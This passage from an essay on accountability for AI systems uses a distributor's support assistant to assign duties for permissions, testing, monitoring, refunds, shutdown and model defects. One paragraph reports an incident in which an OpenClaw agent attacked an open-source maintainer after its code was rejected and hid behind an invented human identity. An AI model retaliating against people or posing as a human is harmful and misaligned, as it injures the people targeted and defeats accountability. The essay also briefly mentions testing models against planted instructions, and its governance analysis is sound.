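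In the same study, 13 of the 15 described a rush to adopt AI without properly considering or reducing the risks. That makes ignorance a weaker excuse. A company can't discover a defect that its vendor conceals, but it can ask its own engineer what the assistant can read. If it doesn't ask because it wants to launch quickly, it should be held responsible for the result as if it had known.

Even a careful company can't meet some duties. Cobbe and colleagues criticized the original proposal for the AI Act because a customer that used an AI service for a new purpose could have become responsible for how someone else had trained and tested the model. The developer could have met that duty and the customer couldn't, but only the customer would have had it. The final Act partly addresses this criticism by requiring the original provider to help in some cases.

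### Shared responsibility

It often makes sense to share responsibility for an accident, because several people could have prevented it. The ticket software's supplier changed a field, an administrator installed the update, the engineer hadn't built a check that compared email addresses, and three managers had approved the release without asking for one. Any of them could have kept the stranger's address out of the reply. Holding only the engineer responsible would give the others little reason to change what they do.

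The danger is that each of them expects someone else to act. Modern software consists of modules, separate parts that people can build without knowing the details of the others. The people Widder and Nafus interviewed readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

An engineer who combined existing parts into a machine translation demonstration thought that the client who deployed the service had the final responsibility. A technical lead at a company that built virtual reality software for defense clients worked much closer to the final use, but was glad that program managers dealt with the customers because this let the engineers ignore some of the social questions. Being closer to the final use therefore doesn't necessarily make someone feel responsible.

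Company routines reinforced the attitude. One participant did no responsible AI work because nobody had set aside time for it. Another, who talked to customers, might have been better placed than an engineer to fill out an ethics assessment, but doing so wasn't part of their job. A third agreed with the executives' decision to cancel two large contracts on ethical grounds but learned of it from an announcement.

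All but one of the 27 participants were men, and interviews show how people describe their responsibility, not how much harm results. Widder and Nafus also accept that dividing the work has advantages. The distributor's engineer couldn't build anything if they had to check the vendor's training data first. Problems start when a team hands over code and leaves a risk for the recipients to handle, but the recipients don't know that it is now their concern.

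One remedy is to divide the response to a failure into separate jobs, each with a clear owner. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The paper applies this distinction to an imagined healthcare example but does not test it. In the case of the stranger's address, the engineer can stop the assistant, an administrator can reverse the update, the distributor can compensate the people affected, and the engineer can add the missing check.

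Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that in some arrangements no amount of effort can make anyone accountable, because nobody involved can explain the system's conduct, accept judgment and face consequences. They developed 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical roles, seven worked in law and seven studied or managed AI's effects on people and organizations.

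Nguyen and colleagues then applied the questions to OpenClaw, a personal agent that some employees bring to work, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one public incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer who maintained an open-source project after its proposed code was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it. The researchers chose OpenClaw as an illustration and relied on three public sources, so 17 out of 20 isn't a typical score for agents. They also leave open the possibility of accountability if the arrangement changes.

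Companies can make such changes fairly easily for their own connections. The distributor's assistant has its own login, a log and named managers who approved its use, so an investigator would know where to start. If the salesperson's personal agent insulted a customer, the company might first have to find out whether a human wrote the message.

Several people can share the work on a duty, but one named person should have to explain how it went. That person also needs someone to report to. The distributor could have each manager report to the executives every three months on their assigned duties, and let the engineer attend so that problems aren't left out of the reports.

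### Six duties at the distributor

The table applies the four tests to the support assistant. The last column lists who should have to explain a failure, often someone other than the person who does the daily work.

| Duty | Who knows of the risk | Who can change it | Who can prevent harm most cheaply | Who profits | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Engineer | Head of IT | Engineer and head of IT, before release | Distributor | Head of IT |
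| Testing | Engineer and support staff | Engineer, within the time managers allow | Vendor for general faults, engineer for local ones | Distributor | Head of customer service, who signs the release |
| Monitoring | Engineer | Engineer, with log access from the head of IT | Engineer and support staff | Distributor | Head of IT |
| Approval of refunds | Support employee | Head of customer service | Finance department, through refund ceilings | Distributor | Head of customer service |
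| Shutdown | Engineer or second person on call | Whoever has the switch | Whoever receives the alert first | Distributor | Head of IT for a working switch, the person on call for using it in good faith |
| Model defects | Vendor, and customers who encounter them | Vendor | Vendor for repairs, distributor for limiting damage | Vendor and distributor | Vendor for the defect, head of IT for the limits |

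The engineer understands the **permissions**, but the head of IT controls them. The engineer should propose the narrowest set that works and explain in plain language what the assistant could reach with it. The head of IT should answer for approving it. If the engineer recommends removing access to credit limits and the head of IT refuses, a short written record should be enough to show whose decision it was. The cost test also gives suppliers a duty, because they choose the defaults. Railway could have made a narrow token the easiest option for all its customers at once, whereas each customer had to discover the danger separately.

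The party that can prevent a given fault at the lowest cost should test for it. The vendor should test whether its model obeys planted instructions, since the results are useful to all its customers. Only the distributor can test whether the assistant applies its returns policy correctly. The engineer should be responsible for keeping an honest test record that includes the failures. The head of customer service should be responsible for releasing the assistant based on that record, and for any deadline that cut the tests short.

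There is less disagreement about monitoring. The engineer reads the logs and can adjust the alerts, and the head of IT should be responsible for giving the engineer enough time and access to do this. Support staff can recognize a wrong reply faster than anyone else. The vendor has a smaller duty, which is easy to overlook if one applies the tests only to the distributor. The vendor may be the only party able to notice an attack that affects many customers slightly, and it should warn them if it does.

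The tests conflict most over refund approvals. The support employee knows the policy and can reject a refund, so that employee seems responsible under the tests of knowledge and control. But reviewers miss many bad cases, and checking every small refund takes staff time worth much more than the money it saves. The finance department can limit the losses far more cheaply by capping refunds and checking the total daily.

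The support employee should therefore be responsible for applying the policy honestly, but not for every improper refund that gets approved. The head of customer service should be responsible for the number of approvals, the time available for each and the information on the screen. If the company disciplines an employee for missing one improper refund out of 200 that day, the employee becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

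**Shutdown** shows why profit is a poor basis for choosing who decides. The head of customer service gains most from keeping the assistant running and has to find staff to handle the waiting tickets when it stops, so they will tend to wait too long. The engineer or the second person on call should make the decision, and the company should bear the cost because it receives the savings when the assistant runs normally. The vendor could also stop the assistant by blocking the distributor's key, but that would leave the service account active, and the vendor can't tell from outside which tickets are urgent.

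The hardest financial question is who should pay for model defects. With the earlier 1% annual chance of a €120,000 leak, the vendor could cover the expected loss by raising the distributor's annual fees by €1,200, or about 5%. Full liability would also give the vendor a strong reason to prevent defects. But one defect can affect every customer at the same time. If 10,000 customers each lost €120,000, the vendor would owe €1.2 billion, which could bankrupt a smaller company and leave most customers unpaid. This risk is a serious argument for some kind of cap on the vendor's liability.

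The argument for capping a vendor's liability is much weaker when the cap also covers defects the vendor knew about and didn't disclose. The vendor had control over those defects and could easily have warned its customers. A fair contract could set a much higher limit for such cases and keep the ordinary cap for defects that nobody had found. A small customer probably can't negotiate this alone, so an industry association, a large buyer or a legislator would have to change the standard terms.

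The distributor still has to use permissions and refund ceilings to limit what a defective model can do. When the engineer finds what looks like a model defect, they should send the vendor a test ticket that reproduces it, with the customer's details removed. The vendor should say whether it can reproduce the fault and when it expects to repair it. Until the repair, the head of IT decides whether the workaround is good enough to keep the assistant running.
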